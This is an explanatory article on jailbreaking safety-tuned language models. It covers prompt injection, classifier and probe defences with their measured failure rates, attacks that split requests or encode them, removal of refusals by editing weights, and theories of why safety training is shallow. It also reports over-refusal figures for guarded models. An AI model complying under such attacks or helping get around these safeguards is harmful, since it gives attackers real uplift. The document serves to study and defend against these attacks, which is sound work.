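# Jailbreaking of safety-tuned language models and the removal of their guardrails

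## What is a jailbreak?

A jailbreak is a way of getting an artificial intelligence (AI) model to do what its guardrails are meant to prevent. Jailbreaks mostly target large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse requests such as those for help building a weapon or breaking into a computer network, and add further guardrails, such as filters on the models' inputs and outputs. Users found ways past ChatGPT's refusals within a day of its release in November 2022, and people have kept finding new ones since. In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5, then one of Anthropic's newest models, over a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic switched the model off for all its customers, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

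### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is first trained to predict text. Developers split a huge quantity of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and run the model over it. At each point the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network, so that the actual next token gets a slightly higher probability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage, known as pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

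Pretraining produces a base model. The model learns a good deal of chemistry and programming because text about these subjects is hard to predict without knowing them. But it does not consistently answer questions, let alone refuse to. Given a question about poisons, it may continue with an answer or with more questions in the style of an exam paper.

Developers turn the base model into an assistant in a second stage, called post-training. Part of this is fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, in this case conversations that show the behaviour the developer wants. Another part is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's outputs and the procedure rewards the kind they prefer and penalises the rest. Safety tuning is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. It trains the model on examples that pair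 such requests with refusals, and uses human feedback to penalise answers that comply. After enough of it, a refusal becomes by far the most likely continuation of any request that resembles those in the training.

Safety tuning rewards a model for changing its output, which the model can do while keeping everything it learned before. No step finds and erases dangerous knowledge. The best evidence that the knowledge usually stays comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that attacks models by arrangement with the companies that make them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes jailbreaks that drew out forbidden information with an accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model with no guardrails. If safety tuning had erased the knowledge, getting past the refusal would have produced vague or wrong answers. This evidence is indirect,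 since AISI graded answers and did not trace what happened inside the models, and it is compatible with some loss of knowledge, though not a large one.

Removing certain material from the pre-training data is more likely to keep harmful knowledge out of a model than trying to erase that knowledge after training. AISI has seen early signs that this can stop a model from learning harmful skills while it keeps the harmless ones, but it is still unclear how precisely developers can target the harmful skills.

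### Where the word comes from

Merriam-Webster's *Jailbreak* entry dates the noun, meaning an escape from jail, to 1910 and the verb to 2007, the year Apple began selling the iPhone. The computing sense comes from Unix jargon. Unix, the family of operating systems to which the iPhone's software belongs, has a command called chroot that confines a user or program to one folder and hides the rest of the disk. Administrators called that confinement a jail. The programmer George Hotz explained jailbreaking in the same terms in a 2009 talk, preserved in The iPhone Wiki's *iPhone Hacking Presentation*. Apple let the owner's computer reach only one folder on the phone, he said, and a jailbreak opened up the whole file system.

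People jailbroke iPhones to install software Apple had not approved. On the phone as shipped, owners could not write to the part of the storage that held the operating system, or run programs kept in the part that held their data. An O'Reilly guide to iPhone hacking defines jailbreaking as removing both restrictions. The word's meaning soon broadened. Barrett (2008), in *Jailbreaking, unjailbreaking; PAQ*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, noted that the name of one program had already come to mean hacking an iPhone by any method, and that owners who changed their minds could "unjailbreak" theirs. Game console owners applied the word to the PlayStation Portable and later to the PlayStation 3, and Sony sued Hotz in 2011 over the PlayStation 3 jailbreak.

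Writers were applying the word "jailbreak" to chatbots about two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Wiktionary illustrates the AI sense of the verb with a quotation from *The New York Times* of 16 December 2022. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, an academic paper from spring 2023, traces the term's spread through blogs and Reddit forums. It explains the term as a loan from operating systems, where an attacker who gains rights that the system never granted has achieved "privilege escalation".

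The analogy with phones is imperfect because an iPhone jailbreak made a lasting change to the owner's device, whereas jailbreaking a chatbot usually leaves the model on the company's servers unchanged. The model fails to refuse only because of what the user typed, uploaded or said in that conversation.

### What is not a jailbreak

Jailbreaking is most often confused with prompt injection, in which a third party's text hijacks a model that is working for someone else. For example, an office worker asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's email, and one message contains a line, planted by a stranger, telling the assistant to forward the company's contracts to an outside address. If the assistant obeys, the office worker is the victim. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to make the model break its developer's rules. Safety tuning against harmful requests offers little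 protection against the email attack, because forwarding a contract can be a legitimate task.

People have confused jailbreaking with prompt injection for as long as the terms have existed. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* treats them as the same thing, and Wiktionary's definition has people jailbreaking a model "using prompt injection". Simon Willison, the programmer who popularised "prompt injection" in 2022, objected to this in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024). His definitions, which the blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, depend on how an application assembles its input. Prompt injection requires untrusted text to be joined to a trusted instruction from the application's developer. That definition is somewhat wider than the email example, since the untrusted text can also come from the application's own user. One attack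 can involve both, as when a planted message contains a jailbreak, but the two call for different defences, and a company that has dealt with one may still be vulnerable to the other.

It is also not a jailbreak when a model answers a request that its guardrails do not block. AISI found that safeguards covered requests unevenly even within a single category of misuse, so some malicious requests succeeded without a jailbreak. Developers allow other requests on purpose. Anthropic, for instance, does not intend its cybersecurity filters to stop people from debugging code or taking malware apart to see how it works, although an attacker could learn something from either. The outcome may be as harmful as that of a jailbreak, but the user has not bypassed anything, so the remedy is to widen the guardrail or reconsider the policy rather than to block a technique.

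People still disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. In June 2026 an AI researcher posted an apparent jailbreak of Fable 5, and an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that it was not one. The researcher had coaxed the model past its conversational refusals. According to Anthropic, this did not defeat the separate classifiers (smaller automated systems that read requests or answers and block harmful ones), and a true jailbreak would have to defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. This standard is reasonable in that a refusal is only one of several guardrails, but it is also convenient for the company whose model is under attack, and Anthropic soon departed from it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, applies the word "jailbreak" even to techniques that unblock only requests very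 unlikely to do harm, and calls them minor. This broader usage is better, because a technique that gets a forbidden answer out of a model is a jailbreak regardless of how much the answer matters.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unlocks one or a few specific behaviours, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Anthropic used this distinction in its defence in June, when it described the finding behind the suspension of Fable 5 as a potential narrow jailbreak and argued that nobody should recall a widely used product over one.

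Breadth matters because serious harm usually takes many steps. Someone who wants to attack a company's network has to find a weakness, write code that exploits it, move from machine to machine and avoid detection. A narrow jailbreak helps with only one of these steps, so the attacker has to find another for the next step, while a universal jailbreak works for all of them. Anthropic's draft scheme for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks scores breadth on a scale, and a technique that works on only one software vulnerability scores zero.

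AISI counts a jailbreak as universal when it works across a range of malicious requests for a given model. A universal jailbreak need not work on every model or every subject, and some of AISI's were for requests about biological misuse alone. People who agree on the facts about a model can therefore still disagree about whether it has a universal jailbreak.

### Hosted and open-weight models

How much a guardrail can do depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on computers that its developer or a cloud company controls. Users reach it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. They see its answers but can't access its weights. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3.3 or Google's Gemma 3.

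The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Much of the protection on a hosted service is in the system, where the company can read traffic, close accounts and fix a weakness overnight. A person who downloads an open-weight model gets only the model, and can turn off any filters the developer supplies with it. AISI adds that the developer cannot patch copies already in circulation.

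Someone who holds a model's weights can also remove its refusals. AISI found that basic techniques do this cheaply by changing the weights. This is often called jailbreaking too, and it is closer to what iPhone owners did, but it differs from a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, which gets a safety-tuned model to misbehave on a particular occasion. Changing the weights produces another model that no longer refuses, and its maker can pass it on to people who have never tried a jailbreak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the person removing the refusals starts from an open-weight model whose developer has already paid for the expensive part.

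Some companies keep a model's weights private but let customers fine-tune the hosted model through an API. AISI warns that this access can introduce weaknesses that are hard to repair.

### Two attackers

Whether a guardrail is good enough depends on whom it has to stop. Security specialists set this out in a threat model, which states their assumptions about who will attack and with what skill, access, time and aim.

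A curious novice with an ordinary chatbot account and a free evening might try a few jailbreaks from a forum to see whether one works. The novice would give up if the first few failed. Even if one worked, the novice might not be able to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

A funded team of experts with months to work can invent new techniques when the public ones have stopped working, and it can keep trying after hundreds of failures. Some of its members know the subject well enough to recognize and discard the model's mistakes. Losing an account is only a nuisance to such a team.

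Two AISI tests show how differently a guardrail can hold up against novices and experts. The institute's experts attacked two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the earlier system. The later one took them more than 7 hours and a new universal jailbreak, and AISI expects that a novice would have needed far longer. A novice with one evening might well have broken the earlier system but very probably not the later one, even though the experts broke both.

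Anthropic's draft rating scheme separates two kinds of skill, knowledge of the field in which the harm lies and skill with language models. A professional hacker may be very bad at jailbreaking, and a skilled jailbreaker may not know what to do with the result. A published technique lets the hacker jailbreak a model without that skill, which is one reason a jailbreak becomes more dangerous once it is easy to find.

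Access can matter more than either. AISI's experts broke open-weight models much faster than well-defended hosted ones. Once somebody has removed the refusals from an open-weight model and posted the result, a novice can download it and doesn't need a jailbreak.

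## What guards a model offered as a hosted service?

A hosted model can have several guardrails between a user and a harmful answer. Claude Fable 5 is a well-documented example. Anthropic released it in June 2026 alongside Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards. Anthropic calls its approach "defense in depth", by which it means that no mechanism is perfect alone, but together they make the model very difficult to misuse.

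Anthropic first limits who may use Fable 5. The model then receives each request along with standing instructions, and may refuse it. Classifiers check the exchange as it happens and can stop the answer or send the request to a weaker model. Anthropic can later review stored conversations and fix any safeguards that someone has bypassed. Each extra safeguard helps only to the extent that it catches what the others miss.

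### Access rules

Anthropic offers Fable 5 to the general public and keeps Mythos 5 for vetted partners, at first those in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software. This split addresses a problem that filters cannot solve by reading text, because a penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its network, asks a model for the same things as a criminal would. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Until it has better ways of limiting access to people it trusts, the company expects to block such work on Fable 5 for everyone.

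A provider learns little about a user from an ordinary account. The US order in June covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had to switch Fable 5 off for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Vetting also excludes people with good reasons to want access. In August, Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic conceded in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that this made it unusable for professional biology research.

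### The system prompt and the refusal

A system prompt is text that a company or developer places before a conversation and that the model treats as instructions. It can quickly correct a habit left by training. Before Fable 5's release, Anthropic's reviewers found the underlying model too ready to give specific guidance on illegal drugs when it judged that the user would take them anyway. They added a passage to the default system prompt telling the model to decline questions about doses and combinations, but still give urgent information that could save a life. Correcting the habit through training will have to wait for a later model.

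Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models indicates how much the prompt contributes. On single harmful requests in seven languages, Fable 5 responded harmlessly 96.94% of the time without a system prompt and 98.51% of the time in the setup used on claude.ai. Opus 4.8, an older model, improved by nearly as much, so the prompt is a more likely cause than anything specific to Fable 5. However, refusals of sensitive but harmless requests also rose, from 0.01% to 0.49%. The prompt protects only the products in which Anthropic supplies it, and developers who use the API can leave it out. Anthropic publishes its prompts and does not consider it a security risk if the model reveals one.

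The main protection against ordinary harmful requests is the model's own refusal. With all outer safeguards off, Mythos 5 responded harmlessly to 97.09% of the same set and refused only 0.03% of the harmless requests. A safety-tuned model can also take a whole conversation into account. In one test, a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, presenting each as a separate technical question, and the model declined the later requests because of what the earlier ones added up to. It could not have done so if the user had spread the questions over several conversations.

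Jailbreaks target safety tuning in particular, and safety tuning alone is a poor defense against them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tried thousands of jailbreak attempts on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had no other protection, and the model blocked only 14% of them. Later models may well do better. The system prompt is a weak backup because it works only if the same model follows it, and a technique that overrides the training may also override the prompt.

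### Classifiers trained from written rules

Classifiers don't depend on the model refusing, so they can block an answer that a jailbroken model would otherwise give. Anthropic uses them on Fable 5 to cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to train a rival model on Fable 5's answers, and work on building frontier language models. Their design derives from a system that Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, described in January 2025.

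That system starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules about what is and is not allowed. For chemical weapons, for example, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. The researchers gave the rules to a helpful-only model, a version of Claude without refusal training, and had it write requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. They created more examples by translating these, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and had another model invent new attacks. Finally, they added a lot of harmless material so that the classifiers would not learn to block anything that mentioned chemistry. To cover a new danger, a developer can edit the rules and generate new examples.

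Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers on this material. The input classifier judges the request. The output classifier has a harder task, because users see an answer appear piece by piece and the classifier has to intervene before the end. After each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will prove harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold. Training minimises a total penalty:

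penalty = λ × (error in predicting the next token) + sum over every position of (error in predicting the label of the whole answer)

The label is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. The weight λ retains some of the model's ordinary language training, which makes the classifier less likely to fit quirks of its examples. During training, the procedure gradually replaces the estimate at each position with the highest estimate up to that position. This matches how the classifier works in deployment, where a single high score ends the answer.

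To test a prototype, the researchers invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying outsiders to report security flaws. About 183 actively took part, trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for a reward of up to $15,000. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417, and the paper's cautious figure of "over 3,000 hours" reflects the low end. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail that the helpful-only model gave. The most successful participant answered six questions in detail similar to that model's, across all of their reports.

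One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a programming error in the software around the output classifier. The error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

The prototype was also unusable as a product, because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a second system, with a longer list of permitted topics and smaller classifiers, to guard against questions about chemical weapons. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds it had not been trained on. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. People usually quote these figures for Constitutional Classifiers, but the thousands of hours of human red teaming tested the prototype, and the second system faced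 only automated tests.

In a smaller comparison, the researchers measured the effect of each layer on a sample of the participants' prompts. The attack success rate was about 16% for the helpful-only model and 14% for the safety-tuned one. An input classifier reduced it to 2%, and input and output classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%. The rate was low even without safeguards because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the classifiers, so the model's answers earned few points.

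### Reading the whole exchange

The output classifier checked answers without access to the questions that prompted them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of attack that exploited this. One scattered pieces of a forbidden request through harmless text, and the model put them together only once it began to respond. The other had the model disguise its answer in wording that sometimes made sense only to someone who had seen the question.

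One safeguard is an exchange classifier, which judges the request, then reads the answer as it is being written, together with everything that led to it. In red teaming on weapons questions, testers found fewer than half as many serious flaws per attempt as they did with the older pair of classifiers. But the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run, because a fairly large model had to read all the output as well.

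Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute needed by arranging classifiers in a cascade. The first classifier uses little compute and checks everything. It passes anything suspicious to a better classifier that uses more compute and decides what to block. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because each one only leads to a second check, which the user never notices.

A hypothetical example shows how much compute the two stages save. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, 100 of them harmful. Stage one flags 5% of the harmless exchanges and 99% of the harmful ones, so 49,995 harmless and 99 harmful exchanges go on to stage two, which uses a classifier that needs more compute. Stage two blocks 1% of these harmless exchanges and 98% of the harmful ones. The service therefore blocks about 500 harmless exchanges and 97 harmful ones, and runs the second classifier on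 about 50,000 exchanges instead of a million. Running it on all million would stop one more harmful exchange, assuming it still caught 98% of them, but would take twenty times as many runs.

Only one harmless exchange in 2,000 gets blocked in this example, yet five out of every six blocked exchanges are harmless. This happens because harmful requests are rare, and it would happen even with a very good classifier. A company therefore can't treat a single block as proof that a user is malicious. Stage two also never checks what stage one lets through, so an attacker who gets past the first classifier doesn't have to get past the second.

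### Probes

Of the options for a first stage, a probe takes the least computation. It is a small calculation on the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes each token. These numbers encode information about the text so far. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. For a model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues put a probe at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier, with 4 billion weights, would take about 8 billion.

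Two adjustments in training made a large difference. The researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd word would not trigger it. They also gave most weight to the positions where the probe's harm score was highest. A harmful answer often begins with the same harmless introduction as a good one, and without this weighting the training would push the probe to flag every such introduction.

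Probes and separate classifiers also make different mistakes, so combining them provides defence in depth on a small scale. On about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, the probe's scores agreed less closely with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, even though the detectors were trained on the same examples. Averaging the probe's scores with a classifier's also worked better than averaging those of the two classifiers.

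The final system uses a probe as its first stage and bases its decision on a weighted average of the probe and a second-stage classifier. Cunningham and colleagues compared it with its predecessors, counting as a high-risk flaw any attack that answered more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| System | Red-teaming attempts | High-risk flaws | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (older pair = 100) |
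|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Cascade with a probe first | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found no universal jailbreak. In a month-long trial on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. The two stages together used about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier.

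The saving in cost is clear, but the gain in strength is less certain than the table suggests. At the two-stage cascade's rate of flaws, 198,000 attempts would have turned up one or two, so finding one is no evidence that the probe made the system harder to break. The red teamers' failure to find a universal jailbreak also doesn't show that none exists. They never found one for the two-stage cascade either, but experts working outside the bounty programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 2025 system's 0.38%, but its own rebuilt version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%.

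A probe works only on the model whose activations it was trained on, so a company needs a new one for each release. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, asked whether a company can predict how good the new probe will be. They trained probes on 20 models from five families, using between 32 and a million labelled examples, for tasks such as recognising a harmful request inside a jailbreak. They measured error as the chance that a probe ranks a random pair of examples, one from each class, in the wrong order, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 0.

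With plenty of labels, the error fell steadily as models grew. For the Qwen2.5 family, on a task of telling true statements from false ones, it followed E = 0.15 × N^(−0.22), where N is the model's size in billions of weights. Each doubling in size cut the error by about 14%, and the error fell from 0.18 for the smallest model to 0.056 for the largest. Larger models also needed far fewer labels. The smallest needed 8,200 to get halfway from guessing to its best performance, and the largest needed 240.

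The same kind of curve fitted the other families and tasks, though with different slopes: a doubling removed 24% of the error in one family and only 7% in another. Curves fitted to a family's smaller models predicted the error for the next larger one to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. These results suggest that models become easier to monitor as they become more capable. But Wu and Wei measured error on fixed sets of examples, which is an easier test than monitoring an attacker who can keep rewording a request until the probe misses it.

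Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers follow the same plan. A probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a language model trained as a classifier, and the system combines the two verdicts to decide whether to block. Anthropic weighted the training examples towards long tasks in which the model works on its own with software tools, because those would allow large-scale abuse. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs after an average of 27 turns, which suggests that a series of ordinary-looking steps can continue for a while before it resembles an attack. The testing firm 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware past the classifiers and failed. It likewise found that they responded to the overall pattern once enough pieces were present, not just to risky keywords.

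### Blocking and rerouting

When a classifier on Fable 5 is triggered in one of Anthropic's apps, the request goes to the company's most recent Opus model (Opus 4.8 at launch), and the user sees a notice naming the model that answered. Developers using the API get a refusal with a stated category by default, but can choose to have the request rerouted instead.

Rerouting makes false positives much less of a problem, since a student with a harmless question gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of none. This lets Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, a policy it calls a safety margin. Anthropic said at launch that the classifiers fired in fewer than 5% of sessions. That rate is far higher than the 0.05% in the Constitutional Classifiers++ trial, even allowing for the difference between a session and a single exchange. The main reason is that the earlier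 system covered only weapons questions, whereas Fable 5 launched with classifiers that caught most requests about biology or chemistry.

When a request is rerouted, an attacker gets only the weaker model's answer. Anthropic found that, with this rerouting, Fable 5 performed nearly identically to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, and concluded that it gave no uplift beyond Opus 4.8. The protection therefore depends on which model is the fallback. By August flagged requests were going to Opus 5, a newer model, which Anthropic considers safe in this role because it is less capable in biology than Fable 5. The company has to repeat that judgement each time it changes the fallback. A drawback of the notice is that an attacker learns at once that an attempt has failed and can change the next one.

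### Logs, bans and patches

Some misuse is visible only across many conversations, so Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including that of business customers. It uses this data to find new jailbreaks, attacks spread over many requests, and false positives. Storing the traffic reduces customers' privacy. Anthropic has promised not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee views it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

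A provider that reviews its logs is too late to block the answer that revealed an attacker, but it can still stop the later steps of the attack. Anthropic expects its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but not to hold indefinitely, and AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test before the launch. The company says it aims to make the remaining jailbreaks slow and difficult enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale.

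The company can close the account of a user whose logs show persistent misuse. Unlike a classifier, a ban also blocks the user's harmless-looking requests, including any meant to prepare the next attempt. It doesn't affect other users if the company has identified the right person. But it lasts only until the person opens another account, and it doesn't stop others from using the same technique, which may already be on a forum.

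Blocking a known jailbreak requires a patch. Researchers at Amazon found the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating one. Within about two and a half weeks, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Such a patch targets a known technique, and attackers can keep looking for others.

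Patches can also loosen a guardrail. In August, after consulting experts, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier to describe permitted uses in detail, and retrained it on new examples. Anthropic reports that this cut biology-related rerouting by about 85% and that the classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI protects its models with much the same layers: trained refusals, classifiers and "offline detection and threat disruption". With GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read a model's activations. The next generation, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in the company's own risk framework. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that with the right tools Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems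 and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI and Anthropic screen for different things in the first stage of a cascade. OpenAI's biology safeguards, as Cunningham and colleagues describe them, begin with a fast classifier that detects only whether an exchange concerns biology. If it does, a more thorough classifier takes over. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of harm or of a jailbreak. A topic is easier to recognise than an intention, and harder for an attacker to hide without making the answer less useful. But a topic filter also sends all harmless biology questions, such as students' homework, to the second stage, which uses more compute.

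OpenAI also separates users by trust, in a way that resembles the division between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, OpenAI limited Astra at launch to defensive work, such as reviewing code for security, and blocked it from creating exploits. It plans to give more access later to members of Daybreak, its programme for trusted users.

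Google (2026) also combines safety tuning with measures outside the model, including safety filters and "conditional system instructions", which can steer a model's answer as well as block it. A system prompt applied only under certain conditions could avoid some of the over-refusal that Anthropic measured with a permanent one. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* divides its measures against misuse into model security and deployment safeguards, and covers harmful manipulation as well as weapons and cyberattacks. ConductAtlas, a site that summarises such documents, reports that Google kept its weapons and cybersecurity mitigations active for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

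Guardrails that read a model's activations have also spread beyond the American companies. Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026) is a plug-in that scores each token using the activations of the model it protects, without changing that model. It can pass flagged content to a separate model for a closer check. On a Qwen model with 122 billion weights, it increased running time by 0.82% to 2.26%.

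## Why does safety training leave gaps?

Some gaps in safety training come from how developers do it, and better methods have begun to narrow them. Other gaps may be permanent. Several mathematical results show that certain kinds of guardrails cannot be complete, though each result depends on assumptions that real systems only partly meet.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed in *Jailbroken* that safety training fails in two ways, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Later research usually starts from this explanation. According to *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025), it is still a hypothesis, though a prominent one, and researchers do not yet understand well enough why guardrails fail under particular jailbreaks.

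### Competing objectives

A safety-tuned model has learned to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims usually agree, but a user can write a prompt that makes them conflict. Training penalises a model for ignoring harmless instructions as well as for obeying harmful ones. The model may therefore comply with a harmful request if refusing would mean breaking a harmless instruction in the same prompt, or writing something very improbable as ordinary text.

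The conflict is part of the training itself. Wei and colleagues cite InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, whose training rewarded answers people preferred but also penalised the model for moving too far from its pre-trained version. They did not expect scale to remove the conflict, because a bigger model trained towards the same mix of goals would still have it.

Researchers tested whether competing objectives leave gaps in safety training, using GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and 32 harmful requests from the developers' own red teaming. Two techniques that relied on competing objectives got GPT-4 to answer 22% and 25% of the requests. Control versions that kept the format but removed the conflict got answers to 6% and 0%. This is good evidence that the conflict mattered, rather than the odd format. The evidence is indirect, though, because the researchers could not look inside either model. They also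 counted any answer that was on topic, even if it was inaccurate.

More recent work has studied the internal activations of open-weight models. *HARC* (2026) reports that recognising harm and refusing correspond to separate directions in a model's activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions diverge most in the late layers, so an input can in principle trigger one without the other. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the internal signs of harm become clearer as a harmful answer continues. Both results are consistent with the competing-objectives explanation, which predicts that a model can recognise harm and still comply. But *HARC* presents the link between the separate directions and successful jailbreaks only as a hypothesis.

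### Mismatched generalisation

Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety tuning does. A model may therefore understand a request in an unusual language, format or encoding, and answer it because it was never trained to refuse anything similar.

New abilities can open new gaps. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo could rarely interpret requests written in one common text encoding, while GPT-4 could read them and answered about a third of the harmful ones. Training against known attacks also left gaps. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play technique, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but for each of the 32 requests some other technique worked. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they called "safety-capability parity". Greater capability doesn't produce this parity by itself, and it is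 only weakly linked to robustness.

The problem has persisted in newer models. *aiXamine* (2026), a set of tests covering several developers' models, found that even frontier models were much safer in some categories of harm than in others. It compares current safety training to overfitting, in which a system learns its training examples too closely to cope with new ones. Outer filters have the same weakness. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), every classifier lost accuracy on prompts written for the study, and one classifier's accuracy fell from about 65% to 24%.

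Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), from the security firm Aladdin Security, report in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* that combining techniques raised the attack success rate on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from 14.3% to 71.4%. This result deserves less weight because the percentages represent one and five of seven harm categories, the test used 70 prompts, and the comparison includes only one of the three techniques on its own. It is consistent with Wei and colleagues' finding that combinations were the most effective, but adds little to their evidence.

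Training against a wider range of attacks can narrow the gap. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) found that training a small open model against a single attack gave it limited protection against others, while training against a mixture also protected it from attacks and requests it had not seen in training.

More reasoning can also make models harder to attack. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that many attacks, though not all, succeeded less often as OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini were given more computation to reason before answering. The success rate sometimes fell almost to zero, although the researchers had not trained the models against these attacks. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit in smaller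 open models, but longer reasoning made models easier to attack when attackers had access to the reasoning steps.

These findings suggest that safety training can sometimes generalize beyond its examples, but the examples still matter. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most when the parts of an attack resemble the training data, and that it helps models more if they are already robust.

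### Shallow safety training

A safety-tuned model can pass ordinary tests even if tuning has changed little more than the first few words of its answers. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which opened with one of two stock refusals 96.1% of the time. They then made the base model, which had no safety tuning, begin its answers with a refusal. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model had already learned in pre-training that text which begins with a refusal usually continues as one, so safety tuning only had to supply the beginning.

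Qi and colleagues compared safety-tuned and untuned models token by token along harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards.

The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

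Safety tuning can make harmful answers rare without making the model less likely to finish one it has started. Suppose a base model has a 50% chance of starting a harmful answer and, having started, an 80% chance of finishing it, for a total of 40%. If tuning cuts the first number to 0.1% and leaves the second unchanged, the total falls to 0.08%. The model looks very safe, but anything that gets it past the opening still leaves an 80% chance that it will finish the harmful answer. Several families of jailbreak work by influencing how an answer begins, and the fine-tuning that removes refusals also changes the opening tokens most.

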